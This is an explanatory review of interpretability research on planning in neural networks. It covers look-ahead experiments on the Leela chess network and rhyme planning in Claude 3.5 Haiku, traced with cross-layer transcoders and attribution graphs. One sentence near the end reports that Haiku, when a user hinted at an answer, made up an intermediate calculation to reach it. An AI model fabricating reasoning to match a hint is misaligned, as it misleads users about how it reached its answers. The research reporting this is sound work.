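A drop of 1.88 is large, but it would not always change the move Leela plays. If Leela gave the knight move a probability of 95 per cent before the drop, it would still play that move afterwards.

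Patching the follow-up's starting square, such as d4, had no comparable effect. Neither did patching the target square of the opponent's reply when it differed from the first move's target. Jenner and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move look worse. They had hypothesized that Leela uses source or target squares, so the results support only part of their hypothesis. Given the network's design, they had expected the changed square and the first move's target to matter, but they write in their post that they were surprised the follow-up's target square did.

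### An attention head that carries information back

Information at h4 has to reach g6 through attention before it can raise the score of the knight move. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 weights. The entry in row g6 and column h4 determines how much g6 takes from h4:

new information at g6 = Σₛ weight(g6, s) × content(s)

When the researchers patched the output of one head at a time, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12) had by far the largest average effect of the 360 heads. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights was the one carrying information from the follow-up's target square to the first move's target square. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information "backward in time", because it goes from a later move to an earlier one. The head's position in the network fits the patching results, in which the follow-up's square mattered around layers 10 and 11 and the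 first move's square mattered most after layer 12.

To test this, they set that one weight to zero. In the example, g6 would then receive no information from h4 through this head, though it could still receive some through others. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

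The control shows that the head matters mainly because of this one connection, at least on the full set of puzzles. But in most puzzles, cutting the connection lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. L12H12 is therefore at most one of several routes, and other heads may carry the same information or take over when it fails. When the first move and the reply have different target squares, though, the other 4,095 weights together matter more than this one. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may do something else in those puzzles.

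The value network shares all 15 layers with the policy network, so the researchers could also measure how the same interventions changed Leela's estimate of its chance of winning. The results were similar, and ablating all of L12H12, not just the one connection, lowered the log odds of a win by 0.49. If Leela looks ahead, its estimate should fall, because the sacrifice no longer wins without the mate on h4. However, both outputs depend on the same activations, so this is not independent evidence.

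### Heads that work out the consequences of a move

For the rook's arrival on h4 to affect Leela's choice of the knight move, the network has to compute what a rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues looked for attention heads that could do this and found many whose attention follows the moves of one type of piece, which they call piece movement heads. In a rook head, for instance, a square takes information mainly from squares a rook could reach from it. By inspecting examples, they identified 22 knight, 27 bishop and 29 rook heads.

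Such heads alone are not evidence of look-ahead, because a network needs information about how pieces move just to compute what is under attack now. Leela's input also already lists, for every square, the squares a piece could reach from it in one move. The researchers therefore tested whether Leela uses the heads for moves a piece could make from a square it has not yet reached.

In the example, Jenner and colleagues would set to zero the weights in all the rook heads that carry information from h4 to other squares, except d4, where the rook now stands. Leela could then still consider the move to h4 but not its effects, so it should fail to detect the rook's attack on the king. They use this puzzle only to explain the method. They ran the experiment on puzzles with more than three moves, where the follow-up still has consequences to work out.

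The log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of those puzzles. The same ablation had little effect when the researchers applied it to the heads for other piece types or used a random square instead of the follow-up move's target.

The control with other piece types links h4 to a particular future move. Cutting the square's connections has a large effect only in the rook heads, and the rook that will move to h4 is still on d4. If h4 were simply a busy square near the king, cutting its connections in the bishop heads should also do damage.

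This ablation removes far more than the single weight in L12H12, and the heads have other uses. The researchers also left out kings, queens and pawns. They found few examples of king moves, at most a handful of queen heads, and separate heads for the pawns' ordinary moves and captures. The experiment therefore identifies only part of the mechanism.

### Decoding the follow-up move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to find the follow-up from Leela's activations, and modelled it on L12H12. The probe receives the first move's target square t₁ and gives every square y a probability of being the follow-up's target t₃:

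P(t₃ = y) = softmax(hᵧᵀ Uᵀ V hₜ₁ + c)

Here h is the activation of a square in one layer, U and V are learned tables of 32 × 768 numbers, and c is a learned offset. In effect, the probe measures how well each square's activation matches the activation at t₁. In the example, the probe receives g6 and should choose h4. A second probe of the same form then receives h4 and should choose d4, which completes the move.

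The researchers trained the probes on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy in predicting the target square of the follow-up move rose through most of the network and peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12. The same probe reached 15 per cent on a copy of Leela with random weights, and guessing at random among the 64 squares would be right less than 2 per cent of the time.

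The random copy shows that the probe did not learn chess tactics on its own from a scrambled version of the board, but not that Leela represents the follow-up as part of a plan. A trained network might mark every square from which a rook could attack the king, and a probe could pick h4 from those marks. A more demanding baseline would be a trained network that can't solve the puzzles, such as Little Demon 2. Jenner, interviewed by Filan (2024) in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, called the probe result "very suggestive" but hard to interpret without the interventions.

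### Why the drop in the odds is stronger evidence

In the experiments, patching h4 usually lowered the probability of the knight move, so the choice of the first move depends on information stored at the target square of a later one. If Leela had marked h4 as a good square for the rook but chosen the knight move through a separate rule about sacrifices near a trapped king, the probe would still have found h4, but patching h4 would not have changed the probability of the knight move.

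Patching other squares had less effect, so the fall is unlikely to be general disruption from putting a foreign activation into the network. The corrupted boards also had little effect on Little Demon 2, which makes it unlikely that patching only disturbed a simple heuristic. The ablation results can't be explained by the chosen heads being important for everything Leela does, because removing other connections in L12H12, or the same square's connections in heads for other pieces, had much less effect.

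A more elaborate heuristic is harder to rule out, because a learned rule for this kind of sacrifice might check that the rook can use h4, and the same interventions would then make the rule fail. Whether such a rule differs from look-ahead is part of the dispute over whether Leela searches or recognises patterns.

All these interventions also work by removing information. They test whether the information about the follow-up is necessary, and in many puzzles it is. Researchers could instead insert information about a different follow-up and see whether Leela switched to the first move that prepares it, much as Bush and colleagues redirected their Sokoban agent onto a longer route. Jenner told Filan that the team had no such result. When they subtracted the direction their probe had learned, Leela often played worse, but other changes to the activations had a similar effect.

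The size of the effect also varies a good deal. In puzzles where a small intervention had an effect, it often reduced the probability of the best move from 50 or 60 per cent to about 10 per cent. Other puzzles showed no effect, even after the filtering. Jenner said the team had examined some of these and could explain them individually, but conceded that the explanations might not convince readers. Leela may solve these puzzles by heuristics, or it may store the follow-up somewhere the researchers did not look.

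### Two later studies of the same network

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, repeated the patching on largely the same puzzles but sorted them by which moves share a target square. Much of the variation in L12H12's role depended on which moves shared a target square.

| Target squares of the three moves | Heads with a notable effect |
|---|---|
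| First move and reply the same, follow-up different | L12H12, with an average drop of 0.73 |
| All three the same | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| Reply and follow-up the same, first move different | None strong |
| All three different | None strong |

The knight puzzle belongs in the first row. Among the puzzles in that row, L12H12's connection matters most when the line ends in checkmate, as it does in the knight puzzle. L12H12 therefore looks like a specialised component for lines that begin with a capture or a sacrifice. There is much less evidence for how Leela carries information back in other puzzles. Cruz also reports look-ahead beyond the third move and signs of alternative lines.

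Cruz found that probes could extract information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect on Leela's choice. The network may use this information indirectly, in a way that patching misses, or it may not use it at all.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied some of the puzzles that Leela fails, which Jenner and colleagues had left out. They calculated which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer, by setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them using filters like those of the original study, alongside 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

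They then repeated the three kinds of experiment on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the follow-up's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. In one mate-in-two puzzle, it lowered the move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. Probes found the follow-up with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

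These results extend the evidence to positions where Leela plays the wrong move, so the original effects don't depend on selecting only its successes. But they also show that look-ahead can occur without determining the move. In 68.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Of the solutions, 87.3 per cent involved a sacrifice. In 97 per cent of cases, the value network rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move Leela played.

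Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers contain a learned preference for safe play, which suits most positions but is wrong in the forgotten puzzles. To test this, they steered the activations in layer 13 so that Leela gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, with the same change, it solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

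## Whether the chess network searches or recognises patterns

Leela's choice of a first move often depends on information about a later one, and two mechanisms could explain this. Leela might search through several lines of play and choose the best. Or it might have learned a huge number of tactical patterns, some of which include conditions on squares that a piece will need later.

Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead, not that it searches. In the team's post about the project, Jenner writes that he strongly suspects Leela sometimes compares lines, but has only anecdotal evidence. The post also describes how a network could look ahead without searching, for example by considering one promising line and falling back on some safe move if that line turned out badly. Jenner told Filan that the experiments can't show whether Leela starts from a desirable checkmate and prepares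 for it, or tries several first moves and judges each by what could follow.

### The case for multi-move patterns

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues doubted that the network looks ahead at all. The commenter suggested that it first learns that a knight move to g6 is often good when the black king is on h8, a white piece covers g8, and a rook or queen can reach the h-file. Training then adds exceptions for positions where the sacrifice fails, such as when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 guards h4. Patching h4 would disrupt a pattern with such exceptions just as it would disrupt a search.

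The commenter argued that the two mechanisms handle new positions differently. If no training game had a bishop blocking this kind of mate, a network that relied on patterns would miss the block, while one that looked ahead would find it by working through the moves.

Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A rule might cover only these exact squares, any rook mate along the h-file, or any rook mate at all, and each broader rule is more like a general algorithm. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle and pointed to the attention heads, which seem to do the same job in many kinds of position. The commenter accepted that the boundary need not be sharp but still regarded all of Jenner's examples as pattern recognition.

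### A test on composed problems

In September 2024 the same critic published a test that used Leela's value network. If Leela plays the first move of a mating combination because it has found the mate, it should also estimate a high chance of winning. The critic collected 193,704 problems from a German association for chess composition. Composers design these problems to be hard to guess, and the positions differ from those in ordinary games. After checks with Stockfish, 1,895 problems remained that had standard rules and exactly one winning move, and 1,274 of those were forced mates in fewer than ten moves.

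Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems. It did better on long mates than on short ones, whereas the critic expected a network that calculates to do better on short ones. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40 per cent on the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30 per cent on those it failed to solve. When White was far behind in material, the estimate fell to almost zero even on solved problems. The critic concluded that Leela recognises tactical potential without finding the win, and ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of its strength, but conceded that the results would also fit a mixture in which look-ahead occasionally helps.

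The result for length is weak evidence. The critic suggested that short problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer moves to work with, so length doesn't reliably measure how far a solver must look ahead. The low winning estimates are harder to dismiss. Jenner attributed them to the problems being so difficult that Leela often gets the first move right by luck, which is why the original study discarded puzzles that a weaker network could solve. The critic had considered such a filter but expected others to object that it selects puzzles transformers are bad at.

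The two disagreed less than their titles suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. The critic then suggested retraining Leela on problems where both sides cooperate to reach mate, though neither had much hope for the idea. Jenner expected Leela to learn these problems faster than a new network would, but mostly because of the patterns it already stored.

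Sandmann and colleagues later measured the winning estimates on puzzles filtered much as in the original study. They compared solved puzzles with "forgotten" puzzles, where an earlier layer favours the correct move but the final output does not. The table's average over possible moves weights the estimate after each legal move by the probability Leela gives that move.

| Puzzles | Chance of winning before the move | Average over possible moves | After the correct move |
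|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 63.0% | 70.4% | 88.6% |
| Forgotten | 21.6% | 23.0% | 75.6% |

The gap between solved and forgotten puzzles is 41 points, compared with about 10 between solved and failed mates in the critic's test. This fits Jenner's explanation that many correct answers to composed problems were lucky. But the forgotten puzzles also support the critic. A search that examined the correct move and valued it at 75.6 per cent would give the starting position about the same value, since the player can choose that move. Leela's estimate is much closer to the average over the moves it might play. Any accurate estimate of how Leela's own policy would fare should be close to that average, so the match doesn't show how Leela computes the estimate, but it does show that the best line affects the estimate far less than it would in a search.

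### Longer lines

Cruz extended the patching experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The five-move puzzles came from the original dataset, and Cruz collected about 2,200 new seven-move puzzles using a looser filter.

Patching the target square of the fifth move had a noticeable effect in most types of puzzle. The effect was small for the seventh move, and a probe predicted that move's target square only slightly better than it did on a network with random weights. Seven moves is therefore roughly the limit of what these methods can detect in Leela, and the evidence for five is much better.

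The size of the effect depended on which moves landed on the same square. A later move's square mattered most when the opponent had just moved to the square of the player's previous move, usually to capture the piece there. It mattered less when all three moves landed on different squares, and least when the player's later move landed on the square of the opponent's reply. The same order held for the third and fifth moves, and partly for the seventh.

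L12H12, the head that carries information from the follow-up's square to the first move's square, showed a similar preference. In some puzzles it carried information from the fifth move's square directly to the first move's, and in some also to the third move's. Another head, L12H17, was more important in lines that don't end in checkmate.

If Leela had learned a separate pattern for each combination, it would not have to treat the third and fifth moves alike. The repeated order suggests that Leela applies shared components at different points in a line, as Jenner's middle position would predict. But a general search should depend on whether a line wins, and there is no obvious reason why it would work differently when two moves share a square. Cruz calls the mechanisms general pattern matching and acknowledges that the study can't determine whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

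### Two lines at once

Cruz also looked for alternative lines, which the original study had filtered out. Cruz selected positions where Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent, and gave a high probability to one continuation after each. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz excluded puzzles that the main line or the weaker network made easy. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified. Cruz reports patching results for four groups of 36 to 111 puzzles each.

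Patching the first move's square in one line made Leela more likely to choose the other line, and patching the third move's square often did the same. For example, damaging the information about the rook's later move in line B could make line A's first move more likely. The attention head L12H12 carried information back within each line separately.

This is good evidence that Leela can represent two possible futures at once, but the switch between them is weaker evidence that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 1. Suppose two first moves, A and B, have equal scores and share all the probability. If patching lowers B's score by 1, the probability of A rises from 50 to 73 per cent, although A's score has not changed. Two independent patterns, each supporting its own first move, would produce the same result. The experiment would show search only if the support for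 each move came from evaluating where its line ends.

Cruz's handmade positions give a reason to doubt that Leela searches. In these positions, two different first moves led to checkmate on the player's next turn, a situation Cruz could not find in the Lichess database. Leela sometimes chose neither move, even in fairly simple positions, although a search would have to follow only three moves to find such a mate.

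### How Leela's choice changes from layer to layer

Sandmann and colleagues read out a move after every layer and ran a tournament between the resulting players. The rating rose from 351 at the input to 993 after layer 5, but only to 1,082 by layer 10. It then rose from 1,117 at layer 11 to 2,268 at the final output. This second rise begins at about the depth where L12H12 passes on information about the follow-up, as one would expect if look-ahead adds to Leela's strength. But many other computations finish in the late layers, and the middle layers may hold useful information that the output step cannot yet decode.

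In one mate-in-two puzzle that begins with a knight sacrifice, the early layers favoured queen moves, later layers favoured captures and then checks, and layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move. The sacrifice became the preferred move only in the final output. These changes alone don't favour either search or pattern recognition as the explanation. They could reflect a succession of increasingly complex heuristics, but search programs also change their preferred move as they examine more positions.

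The forgotten puzzles are more informative. When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's external search on them with its training settings, the correct move received an average of 93.1 per cent of the visits and was the most visited move in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. The search used estimates from Leela's own networks, so those estimates were good enough to find the correct move once the search had played out the moves, even though the policy network alone chose another.

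In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step. Only the last MLP remained, and it cannot use a refutation newly found at another square. The late switch to a different move is therefore more likely to come from a learned preference for safe moves than from a comparison of lines.

The same study gives a reason to reject the critic's strongest conclusion, at least for tactical puzzles. In 2,068 forgotten puzzles, patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the favourite just before the last layer. Cutting the single connection in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 9.8 per cent when the researchers cut all the head's other connections. Also cutting a matching connection in a second head raised the figure to 44.4 per cent. Information about the follow-up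 is therefore often decisive in these puzzles, whether it comes from a calculation or a pattern.

### Unfamiliar positions

The critic's argument implies that a network relying on patterns will fail when a position differs too much from its training data. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this by training a chess transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's best move. They removed from its training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of a game, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour.

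| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Test positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Boards crowded with white knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network solved puzzles with unfamiliar combinations of pieces almost as well as ordinary puzzles, so it can't have relied on memorised whole positions. It may still have recognised patterns that cover only part of the board, since these would apply if an extra queen had little to do with the winning tactic. On the crowded boards, which had up to 15 knights, the network nearly always made legal moves but rarely good ones, so its ability to follow the rules transferred much better than its ability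 to choose between moves.

A poor choice on such a board doesn't rule out search, because a network that searches can still misjudge the positions it reaches. The 2 per cent figure may also overstate the problem, because White is so far ahead that many lower-ranked moves could still win. These results fit a network that combines general knowledge of how pieces move with learned tactical patterns. But they come from a different network, and Mészáros and colleagues did not examine its activations for look-ahead.

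The evidence favours an explanation between search and pattern recognition. Leela uses information about particular future moves, sometimes for more than one line, and reuses components across positions. No experiment has shown it choosing a move by comparing the positions that different lines lead to, and the forgotten puzzles suggest that it often doesn't.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

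A direct test would use a position with two winning lines, A and B, and a safe but inferior move, C. Researchers would gradually lower the value that Leela assigns to the end of line A, while leaving its representation of the moves intact. If Leela searches, it should switch to B when A's value falls below B's, whatever tactics the lines involve. If the researchers then lower B's value too, it should switch to C. Pattern recognition could also make Leela change its move, but there would be no reason for it to switch just as the two values cross.

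Jenner described a rough version of part of this test to Filan. In a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack, blocking one left Leela's estimated chance of winning high, while blocking both made it fall. A search that took the value of the best available line would produce this result, but so could recognising two patterns, if either was enough to signal a win. The team tried the experiment only briefly because suitable puzzles were hard to find automatically.

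The full test also requires a way to change the value of a line without damaging the other information stored on the same squares. Nobody has yet identified a representation of that value in Leela. Studies that break a chess transformer's activations into sparse features, such as *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), might help find one.

The commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues proposed a different test, in which researchers would train a new network both to choose moves and to predict whether a position contains a forced mate. They would remove one tactical theme from the mate-prediction examples but keep it in the move-choice examples. A network that looks ahead could follow the moves it already knows and recognise the mate at the end, while one that relies on patterns would never have learned to connect this theme with mate. The commenter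 expected a network like Leela to fail. Jenner expected it to succeed if the missing theme was narrow, but was much less sure about a broad one, such as every mate on the back rank.

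## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Jenner and colleagues could work out which square a future chess move would use before they looked for it in Leela. Researchers can't work out in advance where to look for a planned rhyme, because a language model might represent the coming word at any token and in any layer, or not at all. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a finished word and traces backwards to find which parts of the computation contributed to it. The team at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, and had expected it to improvise its rhymes rather than plan them.

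### A readable substitute for the model

Haiku's MLP neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had tackled this problem with the transcoder, a wide layer that learns to imitate one MLP layer while most of its units stay at zero. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its units, or features, reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and every later one:

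features at layer k: a(k) = JumpReLU(E(k) · x(k))

imitated MLP output at layer k: ŷ(k) = D(1→k) · a(1) + … + D(k→k) · a(k)

Here x(k) is the running total of activations at layer k, and E and D are tables of learned numbers. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training reduces the difference between ŷ(k) and the real MLP output, and penalises active features so that few are active at once. The largest CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

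Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. One feature in the rhyme study, for example, is active on the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled.

The Haiku CLT imitates the MLPs far from perfectly, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in a smaller, 18-layer research model with a CLT, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of their test prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which hold the difference between the CLT's output and the real MLPs'. They also fix the attention patterns to those from the model's own run. The substitute then produces exactly the same output as Haiku on that prompt, though it may compute it differently. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the method does not explain where their values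 come from.

### From the substitute to a graph

Once the attention patterns are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple multiplication:

effect of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The effects on a feature add up to its total input. An attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, active features, errors and likely output tokens, and arrows for the effects between them. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program ranks the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and removes the weakest. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.

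Lindsey and colleagues then group features with related meanings by hand, so several "rabbit" features become a single box in the diagram. They chose the labels and groups before measuring the effects of their interventions, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Still, the published diagrams are simplified and show only parts of a pruned graph, which describes a substitute model rather than Haiku. The researchers treat the graphs as hypotheses about Haiku and test them on Haiku itself.

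### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The prompt was "A rhyming couplet:" followed by the line about the carrot, and Haiku chose its most likely token at every step. If it had improvised "rabbit", the graph should have shown information about sound and meaning coming together just before the last word. Instead, Lindsey and colleagues found an important part of the circuit at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line:

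1. Features on "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for rhymes with sounds such as "eet", "it" and "et".
2. The rhyme features activate features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit".
3. Just before the end of the second line, the word features activate other features that promote "rabbit" as the next output.

The full graph also contains features for words with the "ab" sound in "grab". These may explain why both candidates rhyme with "grab it" and not just with "it".

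A line break is a convenient place to store such information, because the model can access it through attention at every later token. Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku stores other information there too. For example, features for harmful requests are often active on the line breaks after a user's message.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows that information moved from the line break to the end of the line, but not why the attention heads attended to the line break. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt but omits how the model identified 1945 as correct. For the couplet, the graph omits how Haiku detects that the line is about to end and that it should now use the planned word.

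### Changing the planned word

Lindsey and colleagues next changed the features in Haiku itself. They took the "green" feature from a different poem, where it played the same role as "rabbit" does here. The table lists the main experiments, including results Anthropic describes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

| Change to the features | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "rabbit" | Line break | A sensible new line ending in "habit" |
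| Add "green" | Line break | A sensible new line ending in "green", without a rhyme |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", add "green" | Each token in turn | The last word's probability changed only when the researchers steered at the line break |
| Suppress "rabbit" | Line break | The wording around "like" changed to suit "habit" |
| Add "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems | Line break | The line ended in the added word in 70 per cent of cases |

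The researchers also suppressed the rhyme features and added features for other rhymes, which again changed the probability of the last word. To see the effect on the whole second line, they had Haiku write it 500 times for each experiment on the carrot couplet. With 500 samples, the estimated share of lines ending in a given word should be within about 4 percentage points of the true value. However, more samples of this one couplet would not show whether Haiku treats other poems the same way.

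### Which results could have contradicted the graph

A feature in a CLT contributes to many layers, so the researchers had to decide how far to apply each change. They used constrained patching, in which they calculated the changed MLP outputs in advance and forced those values on every layer up to a chosen "intervention layer". Haiku's own MLPs responded as usual in later layers.

Some effects this method produces are certain to agree with the graph. Suppose a rhyme feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to the "rabbit" feature. It contributes 2 to the input of "rabbit", and everything else contributes 1, for a total of 3. If a researcher sets the rhyme feature to −4, its contribution becomes −2 and the total falls to −1, which switches "rabbit" off. If the "rabbit" feature reads from a layer no later than the intervention layer, nothing in Haiku can change this result, because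 it follows from the same weights and arithmetic that produced the arrow in the graph. The result therefore doesn't independently confirm that the rhyme feature activates "rabbit".

Effects beyond the intervention layer test the graph because they could contradict it. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a mechanism missing from the graph could outweigh the predicted effect, or a chain of several steps in the graph might not exist in Haiku. They consider changes in the model's output the most important check. The last word of the line depends on Haiku's later layers, and a reader can see whether it is "habit" or "green" without trusting any feature labels.

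Even this check leaves the researchers some freedom in how they run it. Ameisen and colleagues describe their choice of steering strengths as somewhat ad hoc. To change an output, they often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value, because setting it to zero was not enough, or add a feature at much more than its typical strength. They suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism. They also typically tried several intervention layers and used the one with the largest effect, and they kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions. A large effect therefore shows that a feature can influence the output, but not how much it normally does.

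Haiku went on writing sensible lines under strong steering, and the last word matched the feature that the researchers had added. Strong steering could also disrupt the model, but disruption alone would not explain either result.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured the change in the features that depend on it. The correlation between the influence shown in the graph and the measured effect was 0.72. They also made the same changes to the 18-layer model and its substitute. The two responded similarly one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The path from the line break to the last word of the couplet may cross many layers, so the effect on that word is better established than the individual arrows on that path.

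The CLT's design may introduce a more specific error. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports experiments on a toy model with a known circuit. The CLT replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links that produced the same behaviour, and the penalty on active features favoured this replacement. In the couplet, this error could hide steps between the rhyme sound and "rabbit". It is less likely to have created the chain through the line break, because it makes circuits look shorter than they are.

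### Evidence for forward planning

The best evidence that Haiku plans forward comes from the tests in which the words of the second line stayed the same. When Haiku writes a whole new line, the steering may affect only the first few words. A line that begins "Upon the meadow's verdant", for example, is likely to end in "green" because of those words alone. But if the line still reads "His hunger was like a starving" and the probability of the last word changes, the changed activations must have caused the difference.

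The experiment at different tokens shows where those activations matter. Jacopin (2026), who independently tested the finding in *Planning or Improvisation?*, explains that if steering worked only immediately before the last word, Haiku could still be improvising, because adding a word's direction there can directly make the model output that word. The line break comes six words earlier, so an effect from there has to last while the model processes the rest of the line. In Jacopin's tests on small open models, steering worked only at the end of the prompt or one token before it.

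The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so there was nothing to suppress at other tokens. The evidence about position therefore comes from adding "green", which could have changed the last word from any token but did so only at the line break. This suggests that Haiku uses a word represented at the line break as the ending of the next line. However, the result comes from a single poem, and steering at another token might have worked at a different strength.

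The experiments also help show what the plan contains. After the researchers added the "green" feature, Haiku ended the line with "green" even though it doesn't rhyme with "grab it". If Haiku had represented only a sound at the line break, it should often have chosen other words that rhyme with "green". One line from the 25 poems suggests the plan also includes meaning. When Lindsey and colleagues added "rabbit" after "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", Haiku wrote "Soft and slow like a timid hare".

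Ma and Rui's worry about planted rhymes also applies to "green". It doesn't apply to suppressing "rabbit", because Haiku had activated that feature on its own and wrote a different ending without it. This is good evidence that, in the carrot couplet, Haiku formed a representation of the couplet's last word at the line break and used it. The 25 poems show that Haiku can use a planted word in the same way in many other poems, but not that it would have chosen a word in advance for each of them.

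### Evidence for backward planning

To find out whether Haiku also planned backward, Lindsey and colleagues made a second attribution graph for the word "like". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features activated a group of comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku replaced this part of the line with wording that led to "habit".

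*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* bases its definition of planning on this study. It requires both forward planning, where representing a future word causes the model to write it later, and backward planning, where that representation also affects the words before it. If a model represented "Austin" on reading "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin" and later wrote "Austin" for that reason, it would be planning only forward, because it could predict "is" without knowing the capital. The couplet meets both requirements because the wording around "like" changed when the planned word changed.

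Lindsey and colleagues describe this as reasoning backwards from the planned word, but a simpler process could produce the same result. Haiku could have learned in training that animals often appear in comparisons, so that a "rabbit" feature makes "like a" more probable. This would still be backward planning, but Haiku would not need to work out a sequence of steps leading to "rabbit" or choose the best of several.

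The examples that Lindsey and colleagues published from the 25 poems fit this simpler process quite well.

| First line | Second line after adding "rabbit" | Second line after adding "green" |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit | Upon the meadow's verdant green |
| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall | Soft and slow like a timid hare | And all the world is wet and green |
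| Boxes of books, a reader's delight | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green |
| There once was a bot named Claude | Who loved to chat like a rabbit | Who tried to be helpful and green |

Three of the four "rabbit" lines introduce the animal with "like a", the same phrase as in the carrot couplet, so Haiku may use a standard lead-in to animals whatever the poem is about. The lines also differ in how well they prepare for the ending. "Hop and bounce" suits a rabbit, and a meadow is a natural place for something green. But "tried to be helpful" would suit many endings better than "green", so that line is evidence of forward planning but little evidence of backward planning. The researchers chose these lines from their successes, so the table can't show how often each kind occurs.

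In the same study, Haiku also appears to work backwards on a hard calculation. When a user hinted at the answer, it made up an intermediate result that would lead to that answer. This shows that a target can influence earlier steps in tasks other than poetry. But the user supplied this target, whereas Haiku formed the target "rabbit" itself.

Lindsey and colleagues also conclude that Haiku considers several alternatives. Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, and suppressing the first leads to the second, which is good evidence that Haiku represents two possible endings at once when it plans. As with the two lines of play that Cruz found in Leela, the experiments did not show that the network searches by following each option to its end and comparing the results. Haiku might just use whichever word has the stronger activation, much as the stronger path suppresses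 the weaker one in the Sokoban network.

### How often Haiku plans

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that in the other half, the CLT may lack features for the planned words, or Haiku may not always plan. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations. The CLT leaves out more than a fifth of the MLPs' output by its own error measure, so it could easily miss a plan, but the features would also be absent if Haiku were improvising.

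In the test that produced the 70 per cent figure, the researchers supplied the word, so that figure is not an estimate of how often Haiku plans either. It is also imprecise. If the researchers added both words to all 25 poems, they succeeded in 35 of 50 cases. If those cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56 to 81 per cent. The test is still valuable because it is the only part of the rhyme study that Lindsey and colleagues describe as using a random sample of poems.

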